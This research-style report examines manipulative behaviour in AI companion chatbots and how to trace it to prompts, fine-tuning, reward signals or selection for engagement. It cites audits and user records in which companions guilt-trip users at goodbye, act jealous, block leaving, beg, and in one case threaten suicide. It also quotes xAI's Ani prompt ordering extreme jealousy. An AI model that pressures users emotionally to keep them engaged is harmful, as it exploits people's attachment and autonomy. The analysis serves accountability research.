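# Tracing manipulative behaviour in AI companions to training data, fine-tuning or reward signals

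## Companion chatbots, how they are built and how they manipulate

An AI companion is a chatbot offered or used as a friend, partner or confidant. Replika, Character.ai, Chai, Talkie and PolyBuzz are among the most downloaded. All run on large language models, which write text one small piece at a time. Hundreds of millions of people use such apps, and earlier research found that talking to a companion can ease loneliness. But users and researchers have also recorded companions guilt-tripping people who say goodbye and acting jealous of users' friends. Manipulative behaviour here means output that pressures a user through guilt, jealousy, withheld information or similar means, whether or not the model or its maker intends it.

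*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) gives an example in which a user writes that it is time to head out and the companion answers, "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." The companion accepts the goodbye, then gives the user a reason to stay. The reply alone doesn't show where that hook came from. Several layers of training, text and software together produce a companion's replies, and any one of them could have supplied it.

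### The layers behind a reply

Pretraining is the first and largest training stage, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge corpus of web pages, books, forum threads and other text. The model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that the piece that actually came next becomes slightly more probable. After enough repetitions, the model can plausibly continue almost any document, including a break-up scene. The model at this point is called the base model. It makes a poor companion because it continues text without reliably taking its own turn in a conversation. Given a lonely message, it may produce a second lonely message or the rest of a forum page. Developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during this and later training stages.

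Fine-tuning turns the base model into a character by training it further on chosen example texts or conversations. It is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT) when the examples show the desired replies. The learning rule is the same as before, but there is far less text and it is much more carefully selected. For a companion, the examples might be dialogues by hired writers, role-play from the web, chats from the app's own users or the output of another model. If the companion's lines in those examples include sulking when the user says goodbye, the finished model will tend to produce similar lines.

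In preference training, the model produces two or more replies to the same message, and a paid rater, a user tapping a thumbs-up or another model judges which is better. Some developers instead record whether the user wrote back. The reward signal is the number or label that training tries to raise. People can't judge millions of replies by hand, so developers often train a second model, a reward model, to predict the reward signal for a given reply. In reinforcement learning, the companion model repeatedly generates replies, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the companion model's weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. Direct methods such as direct preference optimisation (DPO) skip the separate reward model and the loop, and use pairs of replies to raise the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one. Under either approach, a model becomes clingy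 if clingy replies win more of the comparisons, even if nobody wrote a clingy line for it to copy.

This stage is also closely linked to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Most research on the origins of unwanted chatbot behaviour has studied sycophancy, usually in general-purpose assistants, and the findings may not apply to a companion that pleads with users to stay when they try to leave.

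Selection among candidate replies happens later, while the user waits. The system generates several replies, scores each with a reward model and sends the highest-scoring one. Chai's engineers have described doing this with a model of what keeps people chatting. Selection doesn't change the weights of the model that writes the replies, but it can have a large effect on the user. If the writing model ends 10% of its replies with a hook and the reward model always prefers replies that have one, a user whose replies are each chosen from eight candidates will see a hook about 57% of the time (1 − 0.9⁸). Testing the writing model alone would show a rate of 10%.

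The model also reads a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the conversation and usually hidden from the user. In a companion app, the system prompt contains or sits next to a character description, with a name, an age, a backstory and a manner of speaking. Either the company or a user may have written this description. Character.ai advertises millions of user-created characters, so an instruction to be possessive can come from another customer.

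The conversation history comes next. The model retains nothing between messages, so for every reply the software sends it the system prompt, the character description, as much of the recent chat as fits, and often some saved facts from a database, such as a sister's name or a job interview on Thursday. Models continue patterns in the text they are given, so if the last hour of chat has been a melodrama about abandonment, perhaps at the user's own invitation, the reply to a goodbye will probably be melodramatic too.

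The ordinary software around all this filters replies, sets how random the choice of words is and sends notifications. It could also detect when a user says goodbye and give the model an extra instruction or insert a ready-made line, so the words in the chat window may not have come from the language model at all.

Chat systems are generally built with these layers, but companion companies seldom disclose which ones they use or how. An important distinction for tracing is whether a layer changes the model's weights. Pretraining, fine-tuning and preference training do, while a company can change all the other layers overnight and leave the weights as they were.

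Researchers who have the weights can also examine the model's internal activity, which at any moment is a long list of numbers. A concept direction is a pattern in which some of these numbers rise and others fall as a trait such as flattery gets stronger. Researchers can estimate how strongly the trait is present in a reply or a piece of training text by measuring how far the activity lies along that direction.

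### What six apps did at goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots by searching three sets of conversations for sixty farewell expressions, from "goodbye" to "ttyl". Farewells appeared in 23.2% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, in 11.5% of 20,810 with the wellness companion Flourish, and in 11.8% of 2,198 from a previous study of loneliness. The share exceeded half in the longest conversations. Goodbyes are therefore common enough to matter commercially. In Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), De Freitas said that a goodbye gives the app "a voluntary signal" that the user is about to leave, and that an app that earns money from engagement has a reason to act on it.

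For the audit, the team tested the six most downloaded companion apps: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.ai, Chai and Flourish. They expected Flourish, which is run by a public benefit corporation, to be free of manipulation. GPT-4o played the user and held a casual conversation for four exchanges. The researchers then sent a farewell drawn at random from a fixed list and recorded the app's answer. They did this 200 times per app, 1,200 times in all, using a new account or a fresh conversation each time so that nothing carried over. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai offer many companions, so the team picked at random from the popular characters on the screen. Two team members coded every answer and agreed almost perfectly, and the analysis kept only the answers on which they agreed.

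The manipulative answers used six tactics. The most common was premature exit (34.2%), in which the companion makes the user feel that they are leaving too soon. In emotional neglect (21.1%), the companion implies that being left hurts it. In emotional pressure to respond (19.8%), it asks questions that demand an answer. In fear of missing out (15.5%), it tempts the user to stay with something such as a selfie or an unfinished thought. In physical or coercive restraint (13.4%), it uses language that denies the user permission to go, often in role-play, where it might grab the user's arm. In the remaining tactic (3.2%), it carries on as though the user had not said goodbye. The shares add up to more than 100% because some answers used more than one tactic.

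PolyBuzz responded manipulatively to 59% of farewells, Talkie to 57%, Replika to 31%, Character.ai to 26.5%, Chai to 13.5% and Flourish to none.

The paper's reported average of 37.4% excludes Flourish. Including Flourish lowers it to 31%, or 374 manipulative answers out of 1,200. An earlier version of the paper gave 43%, and the phrase "nearly half" in the current version's closing discussion appears to be left over from it. The abstract of a later talk, *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, 2026), has "over one-third", which is consistent with 37.4%.

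The 37% rate comes from conversations in which only the apps' side was real, although the paper's abstract speaks of "real farewells". The apps' replies are valuable evidence because they are genuine output from commercial products. But GPT-4o wrote the user's messages as a friendly, inquisitive person, so the rate applies to that kind of user, and to the characters that happened to be popular that week. The coding is also broad. It counts "You're leaving already?" and questions about whether the user is going somewhere, which a human friend might ask innocently, along with replies that nobody would defend, such as refusing to let the user go.

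De Freitas and colleagues conclude that the tactics are part of the apps' default behaviour because they appeared after only four exchanges. That seems right in that the tactics don't depend on a long relationship. On a platform full of user-made characters, however, the default includes whatever a character's creator wrote, so the large gap between PolyBuzz and Flourish does not by itself show which layer of the system caused it.

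### Whether the tactics hold people

The same team then tested whether such lines keep people talking. In May 2025 they had 1,161 American adults chat for fifteen minutes with Jessie, a companion they had built on GPT-4. When the time was up, each participant had to send one of three ready-made goodbyes, and Jessie gave one of six replies, assigned at random. A control group got a warm farewell wishing them a calm and peaceful day. The other five groups each got one line from the audit, covering every tactic except ignoring the goodbye. (The experiment therefore tested five tactics, although the Gazette's account says all six prolonged the chat.) A button to end the conversation then appeared, and participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

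People stayed longer after every manipulative message than after the control. The table shows the average results and how common each tactic was in the audit.

| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative answers in the audit | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm farewell (control) | – | 0.23 | 15.9 |
| "One more thing" (fear of missing out) | 15.5% | 3.60 | 97.8 |
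| Coercive restraint | 13.4% | 1.59 | 63.3 |
| Pressure to respond | 19.8% | 1.46 | 55.1 |
| Premature exit | 34.2% | 0.98 | 43.1 |
| Emotional neglect | 21.1% | 0.93 | 41.7 |

The widely repeated claim that manipulation raises engagement "up to 14 times" comes from the top of this table. It is correct, but the baseline is almost zero. Most people in the control group sent no further message, and the most effective hook added about three messages and eighty seconds. That could still be valuable for an app with millions of daily conversations.

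To find out why people stayed, the researchers asked them how much anger, curiosity, guilt and enjoyment they had felt on reading the reply, then tested statistically which feelings could account for the extra engagement. Curiosity partly explained the effect of the "one more thing" hook on messages, words and time. Anger helped explain the extra messages and words in every manipulative condition, but not the extra time, because people wrote back to object and did not linger. One told the pleading companion, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the effect. The finding on enjoyment is the researchers' main reason for calling the tactics manipulative instead of merely engaging.

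The team also read 250 of the conversations that had continued past the goodbye, 50 for each tactic. In three quarters of them, the participant repeated that they were leaving. Although participants had known the companion for only 15 minutes, over 40% of the conversations contained the kind of polite replies people give when saying goodbye to another person, including reassurance when the companion had begged.

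The setting limits what one can conclude. The participants were paid strangers in a single session, and they said goodbye because a pop-up told them to, not because they had their own reason to leave. The absence of guilt is the result least likely to transfer to ordinary use. De Freitas and colleagues expected it, since guilt tends to need an established bond, and someone two years into a relationship with a companion may react differently to "I need you!". The comparison is also flawed because the control reply closes the conversation, while a user who reads "I want to say one more thing" has to write back to find out what it is. The experiment had no condition with an open but innocent ending, such as a friendly question about tomorrow, so part of the effect may come from leaving the conversation open.

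There were two follow-up experiments. One, with 1,160 people, found no difference in the hook's effect after five and fifteen minutes of chat, so the hook needs very little acquaintance to work, though both chats were short. In the other, 1,137 people read a scripted goodbye from an invented app and rated how likely they would be to quit it, on a scale of 100. The neutral goodbye scored 45.6, the pleading line 70.0 and the restraint line 73.8. The "one more thing" hook, at 43.0, was no worse than the neutral goodbye.

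So the tactic that was best at keeping people in the conversation was also among the least damaging to the company. De Freitas told Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that people are "not very good at detecting" this kind of manipulation. His own data suggest they are slightly better at it than that, since people who read the scripted goodbye rated the hook as more manipulative than the neutral reply, though they did not hold it against the app. According to the abstract of his 2026 talk, curiosity keeps fewer people in the conversation when they perceive manipulative intent.

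The two most common tactics in the audit, premature exit and emotional neglect, were the weakest in the experiment. The "one more thing" hook was only the fourth most common, although it would be expected to dominate if the apps' replies had been shaped purely by what makes people write back. This comparison is thin evidence, because the experiment used one line per tactic on people with no attachment to Jessie, and real users may respond to pleading far more than they did. Still, the mix of tactics resembles ordinary sentimental dialogue at least as much as the output of a system well tuned for retention.

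### Jealousy and possessiveness

Jealous behaviour in a companion chatbot is harder to audit than its response to a goodbye, because it appears when a user mentions other people and may take weeks of conversation to emerge. The limited evidence comes mostly from users' own records.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*, collected six years of posts, up to March 2023, from the largest Reddit forum for Replika users. They extracted 35,390 excerpts involving 10,149 users from screenshots of chats in the posts. Two researchers coded 2,000 excerpts by hand to build a list of harmful behaviours, and GPT-4o then coded the rest. Its agreement with the human coders was acceptable but far from perfect (a Cohen's kappa of 0.66, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is chance). About 29% of the excerpts contained harmful behaviour.

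The resulting taxonomy has thirteen behaviours in six groups. The relevant group is relational transgression, behaviour that breaks the rules of a relationship, which accounted for 25.9% of the harmful instances. Half of those were disregard, such as changing the subject when a user said their daughter was being bullied. Control made up 6.2% of the harmful instances. In one case, a Replika told a user to leave work early "because you want to spend more time with me". Infidelity made up 3%, and manipulation made up 3.5% (365 instances). Manipulation included emotional blackmail, such as jealousy when users talked about their human relationships.

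Zhang and colleagues do not count jealousy separately. They group it with gaslighting, deception and nudges to buy virtual clothes, which together account for 365 excerpts, about 1% of the total. These figures can't be converted into a rate for ordinary chats because people choose to post screenshots that are funny, touching or alarming, a sampling problem the researchers acknowledge. Their data also stop in early 2023, and the models behind such apps have changed a great deal since then. The excerpts do show that Replika produced jealous and controlling lines and that users noticed.

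The taxonomy by Zhang and colleagues also sorts harmful exchanges by who began them, the user or the AI, and by whether the AI took part directly or only encouraged the harm, which is useful for tracing. In Replika's role-play mode, users often start a scene with an action between asterisks, and the model continues it, sometimes into violence that the user never asked for. A jealous outburst in a scene that the user set up as a lovers' quarrel needs a different explanation from one that interrupts a chat about having lunch with a friend.

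More recent evidence comes from people in long relationships, whom the farewell experiments could not reach. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) reports interviews with sixteen people who had a romance with an AI companion when they were between 18 and 25, thirteen of whom also shared excerpts from their chats. The companions coaxed users into further conversation, claimed to need their care and sometimes begged for love. One threatened suicide when the user suggested ending the relationship. These accounts show that the pressure can go well beyond a wistful remark at the end of a chat, but not how common it is, since they come from only sixteen volunteers, some of whom the researchers approached because they had already posted about their experiences.

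Chen and Hiniker write that these systems "are designed to hold onto users tightly". They may be right, but they studied what companions wrote and how users felt about it, which cannot show whether developers designed the behaviour.

### Three candidate origins

De Freitas and colleagues do not settle what causes the behaviour. They name model optimisation, prompting by developers and unplanned effects of fine-tuning as possible explanations, and add that designers may not know how prevalent the behaviour is. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) gives a longer list of possible causes for harmful traits in general, including training data that expresses the trait, optimisation for engagement (which the makers of the Chinese companion XiaoIce have openly pursued), commercial incentives, hurried product cycles and design for believability, meaning design that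 helps users forget that the companion may feel nothing. The paper presents all of these as hypotheses for others to test. Some are reasons why a company might act, and some are ways a behaviour could get into a model. There are three main candidates of the second kind.

Someone may have written the manipulative behaviour into the system prompt, the character description or the surrounding software. The instruction could be a direct order to keep users talking or something more innocent, such as a description of a character who hates being alone.

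Reward signals may select for manipulative behaviour that nobody asked for. If replies containing guilt or suspense drew more messages or better ratings, preference training or the choice among candidate replies would have favoured them.

The manipulative behaviour may instead be imitated from training text. Novels, scripts, forums and chat logs contain many people who beg a lover not to leave or resent the lover's friends, and a model that learned to continue such text may produce similar lines when a user says goodnight. Some Replika users suspected something similar, that "toxic users" had been training "toxicbots".

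## What it means to trace a behaviour to a cause

Any of these candidate origins could explain the behaviour of a given app, and two or three could be at work together. Deciding between them takes a testable definition of cause. Here, a layer causes a behaviour if changing only that layer changes how often the behaviour occurs. To find out whether a character description causes guilt-tripping, an auditor would send one app several hundred goodbyes, swap the description for a neutral one, send the same goodbyes again and compare how often the app guilt-trips the user in each case.

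Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, express this in symbols for the stages of training. Y(1) is the finished model's behaviour when a stage took place, Y(0) is its behaviour had the stage never happened, and the effect of the stage is Y(1) − Y(0). The notation comes from statistics, where a well-known difficulty is that a patient who took a drug can't also not have taken it. This difficulty nearly disappears when studying a chatbot's prompts and surrounding software, because anyone who controls the system can restore the same starting point and run the conversation both ways as often as they like. It is harder to avoid when studying training. To observe Y(0), Zhang, Du and colleagues went back to the checkpoint before a stage, left the stage out and ran the later stages from there, which is feasible for small models but extremely expensive for the pretraining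 of a large one.

Models choose their words partly at random, so comparing the two versions means comparing rates over many goodbyes. De Freitas and colleagues sent 200 to each app. With that many per version, a measured drop from 20% to 10% would have a margin of error of about seven points either way. The drop also doesn't show what caused any single reply, since the model still guilt-trips some people without the prompt.

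Keeping everything else the same is difficult. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) examines a chatbot that helps people reflect on their careers. The trial team rewrote its system prompt between two studies because participants had found the chatbot repetitive. The second study used the same model and activities, but it also had new participants. The paper only describes the differences in the chatbot's behaviour, since "they could come from the prompt, the population or both".

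The effect of a cause also depends on the alternative it is compared with. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro, a general-purpose model, under two system prompts. Both gave it a hidden goal, but the first also told it to use particular manipulative cues, while the second instead told it not to deceive. Manipulative cues appeared in 30.3% of replies under the first prompt and 8.8% under the second. The wording mattered, but 8.8% is not the rate for a model with no prompt, because the second prompt still gave the model a hidden goal. The study's control group doesn't supply that rate either, since those participants read information cards and never talked to the model. An auditor of AI companions also has to choose a baseline, because replacing a clingy character with a cheerful one may give a different result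 from removing the character altogether.

### Which layer, what inside it, and who knew

Suppose guilt-tripping falls when the auditor swaps in the neutral description. The auditor now knows which layer makes the difference, but not which part of that layer is responsible. A character description can run to several paragraphs, and the line that matters might be an order to keep the user talking or a piece of backstory about a woman who grew up alone and dreads an empty house. If the layer is a training stage, the auditor next looks for the cause in particular dialogues or in the score that training optimised.

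For Zhang, Du and colleagues, this depends on how finely one divides the training, since their "stage" can be the whole of fine-tuning or a single batch of examples. A search through single batches can fail where a search through larger stages works. In one test, they mixed tampered pictures into the training data of an image classifier. Their method could still detect the bad batches when the pictures were spread evenly through training, but less clearly than when they were concentrated in a few batches. Jealous lovers are similarly scattered through human writing. If the result carries over from pictures to text, pretraining could be the source of a companion's jealousy without any particular book or forum standing out as the cause.

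Testing the model can't show whether anyone intended the behaviour, foresaw it or knowingly kept it. The person who wrote the line about the empty house may have wanted only a sad character. If a manager later read the goodbye transcripts, looked at the retention chart and left the line in, that manager knowingly kept the behaviour, but the app's output is the same in both cases. A company could also order its companion to plead, and the model could still just wish people goodnight. Evidence of what people intended or knew is in messages, test logs and launch decisions, and how much of it matters depends on the legal test.

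Writing about companions often treats these questions as one. In *Harvard Research Finds That AI Is Emotionally Manipulating You*, Tangermann took the tactics' appearance by default as a sign that "the software's creators are trying to prolong conversations". De Freitas and colleagues say their audit supports the view that "design intent" influences how an app behaves, though they leave open where the tactics came from. Chen and Hiniker also talk of design, but their term "Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns" is more careful, because it could cover behaviour that nobody planned. It refers to interface patterns that exploit the impulse to build and tend relationships, in ways that serve the product at the user's expense.

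### When two layers act together

Changing one layer at a time reliably shows how much each layer contributes only if the layers act independently. A hypothetical app has a persona prompt describing a companion who hates goodbyes, and it also selects among candidate replies based on engagement. An auditor tests all four combinations of these two features being on or off, and records how often the companion guilt-trips users who say goodbye.

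| Invented rates of guilt-tripping | Selection off | Selection on |
|---|---|---|
| No persona prompt | 4% | 10% |
| Persona prompt | 20% | 60% |

With selection off, adding the prompt raises the rate from 4% to 20%, or 16 percentage points. With selection on, the same prompt raises it from 10% to 60%, or 50 points. Both measurements are correct. Selection likewise adds 6 points without the prompt and 40 with it. Selection can only pick from replies the model has written, so it has less effect when the model rarely writes a guilt trip.

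This makes it hard to divide the 56-point increase that the two layers produce together. If each layer is credited with the drop in the rate when only that layer is removed, the total is 50 + 40 = 90 points. If each is credited with the increase it produces on its own, the total is 16 + 6 = 22 points.

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors, makes the shares add up. It introduces the layers one at a time in every possible order, notes how much the rate rises when each arrives, and averages. With two layers there are two orders, so the calculation is short:

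- Persona prompt: (16 + 50) ÷ 2 = 33 points
- Engagement-based selection: (6 + 40) ÷ 2 = 23 points

The shares sum to 56, as they should. But no experiment on this app would show an effect of 33 or 23 points, and very different apps can have the same shares. Take a second invented app with rates of 4% with neither layer, 37% with the prompt alone, 27% with selection alone and 60% with both. The layers' effects add in this app, and the Shapley shares are again 33 and 23. Deleting the prompt would leave guilt-tripping at 27% of goodbyes in the second app but 10% in the first, so anyone deciding what to fix needs the four rates.

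Giving the two orders equal weight is also a convention. If the company had already been running selection for a year when somebody wrote the prompt, only one order happened, and in that order the prompt added 50 points. The size of the interaction also depends on the scale. The prompt multiplies the rate by five with selection off and by six with it on, so its effect looks almost constant when measured as a ratio.

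Some evidence suggests that the effect of a real prompt depends on the model, although it comes from general-purpose models. *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark of manipulation over long conversations, gave DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4 system prompts that pushed them towards a goal. Changing the goal substantially altered the mix of manipulative strategies DeepSeek-V3.2 used. The paper suggests that stronger alignment, meaning training that keeps a model within its makers' limits, may stop such prompts from producing effective pressure. If that is right, the same instruction could have a large effect in one app and hardly any in another.

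### When either layer would be enough

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a company has fine-tuned its model on possessive romance dialogues and also written a possessive character prompt. The model guilt-trips users at 4% of goodbyes with neither the fine-tuning nor the prompt, and at 60% with either or both. When the auditor removes the prompt, the rate stays at 60%. It also stays at 60% when the auditor restores the prompt and swaps in a model that wasn't fine-tuned on the dialogues. By the simple test, neither the fine-tuning nor the prompt is a cause, even though together they raise the rate by 56 percentage points.

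Philosophers call this overdetermination. Their standard example is two people who throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, when either rock alone would have broken it. Zhang, Du and colleagues cite this example as typical of the small problems that formal theories of responsibility deal with, and see serious difficulties in applying such theories directly to training a large model.

For a chatbot, the remedy is to test each layer with the other switched off, and to test removing both. These tests show that either layer adds 56 points on its own. The Shapley shares of 28 points each show that both layers contribute, but the shares would be the same if each layer independently added 28 points. The case is plausible because a company that wants a possessive character has reason both to write one and to collect dialogues that sound like one. An engineer who checked the layers only one at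 a time could conclude in good faith, but wrongly, that neither contributes.

The same problem affects methods that estimate the effect of training without retraining the model. The estimator of Zhang, Du and colleagues calculates the effect of each small training step and adds up the steps in a stage, so its estimate for removing two stages is the sum of its estimates for removing each one. If either stage alone were enough to produce the behaviour, a perfect estimate for removing each one would be zero. The estimate for removing both would then also be zero, even if removing both would eliminate the behaviour.

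Zhang, Du and colleagues acknowledge that their approximation may be insufficient when such higher-order effects are large. They also prove a limit on its error that grows with the number of training steps after the stage in question, so attribution is less reliable for early stages, such as pretraining, than for late ones. Where they could check their estimates against actual retraining, estimated and true effects correlated at between 0.86 and 0.98 for a Gemma-3 language model trained in three stages to detect toxic comments, and at between 0.55 and 0.84 for a model that classified photographs of faces. They leave open whether the method works on large models.

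### The causal graph of Knox and colleagues

Each example so far had two possible causes. Knox and colleagues propose eight common causes and arrange them in a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow stands for a possible influence. Arrows run from the causes to a harmful trait of the companion, and from the trait to harms such as reduced autonomy or a decline in the user's human relationships.

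High attachment anxiety is the trait that covers jealousy and guilt-tripping. It includes excessive neediness, manipulation when the user spends time with others, and hostility when the user seems unavailable. One example is the Bing chatbot, which in 2023 told the reporter Kevin Roose that he was not happily married, because he was not with it. Another is a Character.ai character named "possessive boyfriend". The two seem to have different causes. The character's name is practically an instruction to be jealous, while Bing's chatbot was part of a search engine and was not marketed as a jealous partner.

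Knox and colleagues name all eight causes as possible sources of this trait. The right-hand column of the table adds what a test would have to vary.

| Candidate cause | Suggested route to anxious attachment | What a test would vary |
|---|---|---|
| Training data that expresses the trait | Models learn from jealous posts online and from dramatic fiction | The training text |
| Misaligned optimisation objectives | Training for engagement favours the tactics of an insecure partner | The reward signal |
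| Designing for believability | Designers want the companion to seem to have feelings, anxious ones included | The character or the fine-tuning |
| Designing for first-order agency (what users want now, even if they wish they didn't) | Users pick insecure, controlling characters, some modelled on fiction | The choice of characters |
| Digital nature of the companion | Constant availability and monitoring amplify possessiveness | Hours and access |
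| Commercial incentives | Companies put engagement figures ahead of well-being | The source of revenue |
| Short product-design cycles | Companies release products before testing how attachment develops | Time spent on testing |
| Lack of norms for such relationships | Developers feel little pressure to add safeguards | Rules or standards |

Commercial incentives and short design cycles can affect the user only through things an engineer can change within a single app, such as the training text, the reward signal or the character. Knox and colleagues mostly leave out arrows from one cause to another, though they mention in a footnote that commercial incentives could shorten design cycles. The missing arrows matter for tracing because, if a company trains for engagement to earn money, the incentive and the reward signal are on the same causal path. An auditor who counted both would count one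 effect twice, and one who held the reward signal fixed while varying the incentive would wrongly conclude that the incentive was harmless. The arrows also cannot show how causes combine. The persona prompt and the selection step from the invented app would appear as two separate arrows, with no sign that each multiplies the other's effect.

Knox and colleagues describe each link in their graph as "a causal hypothesis that could be tested through future empirical work", including randomised trials. The graph is a good list of hypotheses to test, but it isn't evidence that any of them holds in a particular app.

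### What a comparison between apps can show

The closest thing to a causal finding about real companions is that the wellness app Flourish gave no manipulative answer to any of the audit's 200 goodbyes. The conclusion drawn from this result has become stronger as others have repeated it. De Freitas and colleagues wrote that manipulative design "is not inevitable". The Star's *Harvard researchers just documented how AI emotionally manipulates people* (2025) added, "It's a choice." An academic review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026), concluded that manipulation is "a design choice rather than an unavoidable feature of AI companionship".

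One counterexample is enough to show that manipulation is avoidable, and Flourish's zero out of 200 is hard to reconcile with a true rate above about 1.5%. The result also matters for Knox and colleagues' definition of harm, under which a companion harms people if they end up worse off than they would have been without it, or with a more responsibly designed one. Flourish shows that a companion that behaves better at goodbyes can exist. It doesn't show whether an app that sells romance and drama could match that record and still please its customers, because Flourish sells neither.

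Calling the gap a "design choice" goes further, because it attributes the gap to a decision by the companies, and the audit can't establish that. Flourish differs from the other five apps in many ways. It was the only one with no premium add-ons at the time. It offers one supportive companion, whereas PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai offer many characters. The models, prompts and training data probably differ as well. The testing also differed. De Freitas and colleagues started conversations with Flourish and Chai automatically, through programming interfaces the two apps provided, and these apps had the lowest rates. That may be a coincidence, but six apps are too few to tell.

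Business models only loosely explain which apps manipulate users, though they are the most popular explanation. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all carried advertisements. The first two had the highest rates of manipulation, but Chai had less than half the rate of Replika, which carried no advertisements. Chai's engineers have also described choosing replies for engagement. Its lower rate does not show that such selection is harmless, because Chai differs from its rivals in other ways too.

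Two opposite histories would produce the same audit results. The underlying models may produce pleading replies to goodbyes because human text is full of pleading, and Flourish may have trained or filtered the habit out while the other companies did nothing. Or the models may reply politely by default, and the other companies may have added prompts or rewards that led to pleading while Flourish did nothing. "Choice" describes the other companies' part better in the second history, because in the first they may never have noticed the fault they failed to remove.

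To tell these histories apart, researchers would have to run PolyBuzz's characters on Flourish's model and Flourish's prompt on PolyBuzz's model, using the same goodbyes in every test. Outsiders can't do that without the companies' help, but they can run a smaller version on any app that lets users write their own characters, by changing only the character's description.

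## Behaviour written into prompts and characters

The most direct way to make a companion act jealous is to write jealousy into its instructions. The best-documented case is Ani, an animated girlfriend character that Elon Musk's company xAI added to its chatbot Grok in July 2025. Ani's system prompt, as published by outsiders, puts the character in a codependent relationship with the user and includes the lines "You are EXTREMELY JEALOUS. If you feel jealous you shout expletives!!!"

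### How Ani's prompt became public

The text surfaced on July 14, the day Ani launched, when the X user @techdevnotes posted what they claimed were the character's instructions, according to Know Your Meme's *Grok Ani AI Companion*. Within days, MediaPost's *xAI's Chatbot 'Companions' Raise Safety, Moderation Concerns* quoted the same wording and attributed it to xAI. Neither article explained how anyone had obtained the text.

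A month later, 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reported that Grok's website was exposing the prompts of several characters, including Ani's. TechCrunch confirmed the exposure, according to TipRanks' *Grok's Various Role-Play Personalities Have Been Exposed Publicly*. The firmest confirmation came in early 2026, when a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, quoted the jealousy lines from Grok.com source code that the newspaper had obtained and verified. Musk and xAI did not respond to the newspaper's request for comment.

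The Post's quotations cover jealousy, possessiveness and a demand for adoration, but not codependency. The evidence for the codependency line comes from copies made by outsiders, such as an undated repost, *xAI Ani System Prompt*. The line is still very probably genuine. In the repost, it comes just before the adoration line, which is missing the same apostrophe ("the users UNDIVIDED ADORATION") as in the code the Post verified. The launch-day version also misspells "codependent" the same way as the repost.

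xAI seems to have softened the text later. Tech Dev Notes' *Ani*, a fan page from around August 2025, lists the trait "Subtly Overly Possessive" and describes the codependent relationship as something Ani "secretly desires", though another passage on the page still has the character as extremely jealous. In November a GitHub user, thedtvn (2025), submitted two files named "Ani" and "Ani (Old Prompt)". An automated review of the submission quoted a sexual instruction from the old file that also appears in the Post's code, and from the new one a much milder line about keeping conversations flowing naturally. When another user asked whether the files were made up, thedtvn answered that they had leaked from the app. None of this comes from xAI, and the Post's article doesn't date its code. A change is likely, but its date and the reason for it are unknown, so a user's complaint from August and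 an auditor's test in December could easily concern different prompts.

### What the text proves

Somebody at xAI instructed Ani to be jealous, more than once and partly in capitals. The public evidence on whether this produced the behaviour is one user's recollection. For *Elon Musk gambles on sexualised AI companions*, a 2025 New York Times report, Conger spoke to a user called Carlos, who had been chatting with Ani four or five times a day. Carlos said that Ani "just went berserk on me", with swearing and jealousy, when he told her he was married and wanted to stop the intimate conversations. The swearing closely fits the instruction about expletives, but there is no way to know what Ani would have written without it.

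The purpose of Ani's prompt is harder to establish. Siddiqui and colleagues write that xAI deliberately told Ani to hook users and keep them chatting. However, the lines they quote for Ani call for jealousy, adoration and sex, and the longer repost doesn't mention goodbyes or making chats last. Clearer instructions to retain users appear in the prompts of xAI's other companions, one of which included "toss in a fun question or a random story" if the conversation stalled. Two people also told the Post that Musk championed a metric called "user active seconds" in meeting after meeting. That is good evidence of what the company wanted in general, but it doesn't show what the person who typed "EXTREMELY JEALOUS" had in mind, which may have been a stock figure from anime.

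In the repost, the jealousy lines appear under a heading marked "DO NOT MENTION UNLESS ASKED". xAI more likely added this instruction to stop the character from reciting its own profile than to hide the lines, because the same words also follow the headings for Ani's tone of voice, clothes and dance moves.

The prompt also doesn't explain why a few words were enough for the model to play the part. That depends on what the model had already learned from human text, and xAI's later training may have contributed. Former employees told the Post that the team that labels Grok's output had worked to train it for sexual conversations. If that training also taught the model to act possessive, deleting the jealous lines from the prompt might change very little.

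### Why reading a prompt is not enough

Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR in *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) that language models don't "precisely understand their system prompts". Two incidents with the general-purpose version of Grok, both in the month Ani launched, support his claim.

In the first case, Grok began producing antisemitic posts and calling itself MechaHitler. NPR linked the outburst to a new instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, which xAI then removed. A few days later the @grok account posted an explanation, reproduced by the programmer Willison (2025), that cited "multiple ablations and experiments" (an ablation removes one part of a system to see what changes). The account attributed the behaviour to three lines in the prompt. The line NPR had quoted was not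 among them, but one was a similar instruction not to be afraid to offend. The other two look harmless. One was to reflect the tone of the post being answered, and the other was to reply like a human and "keep it engaging". A companion's prompt could easily contain either. The explanation gave no rates or sample sizes, so outsiders cannot judge how strong the result was.

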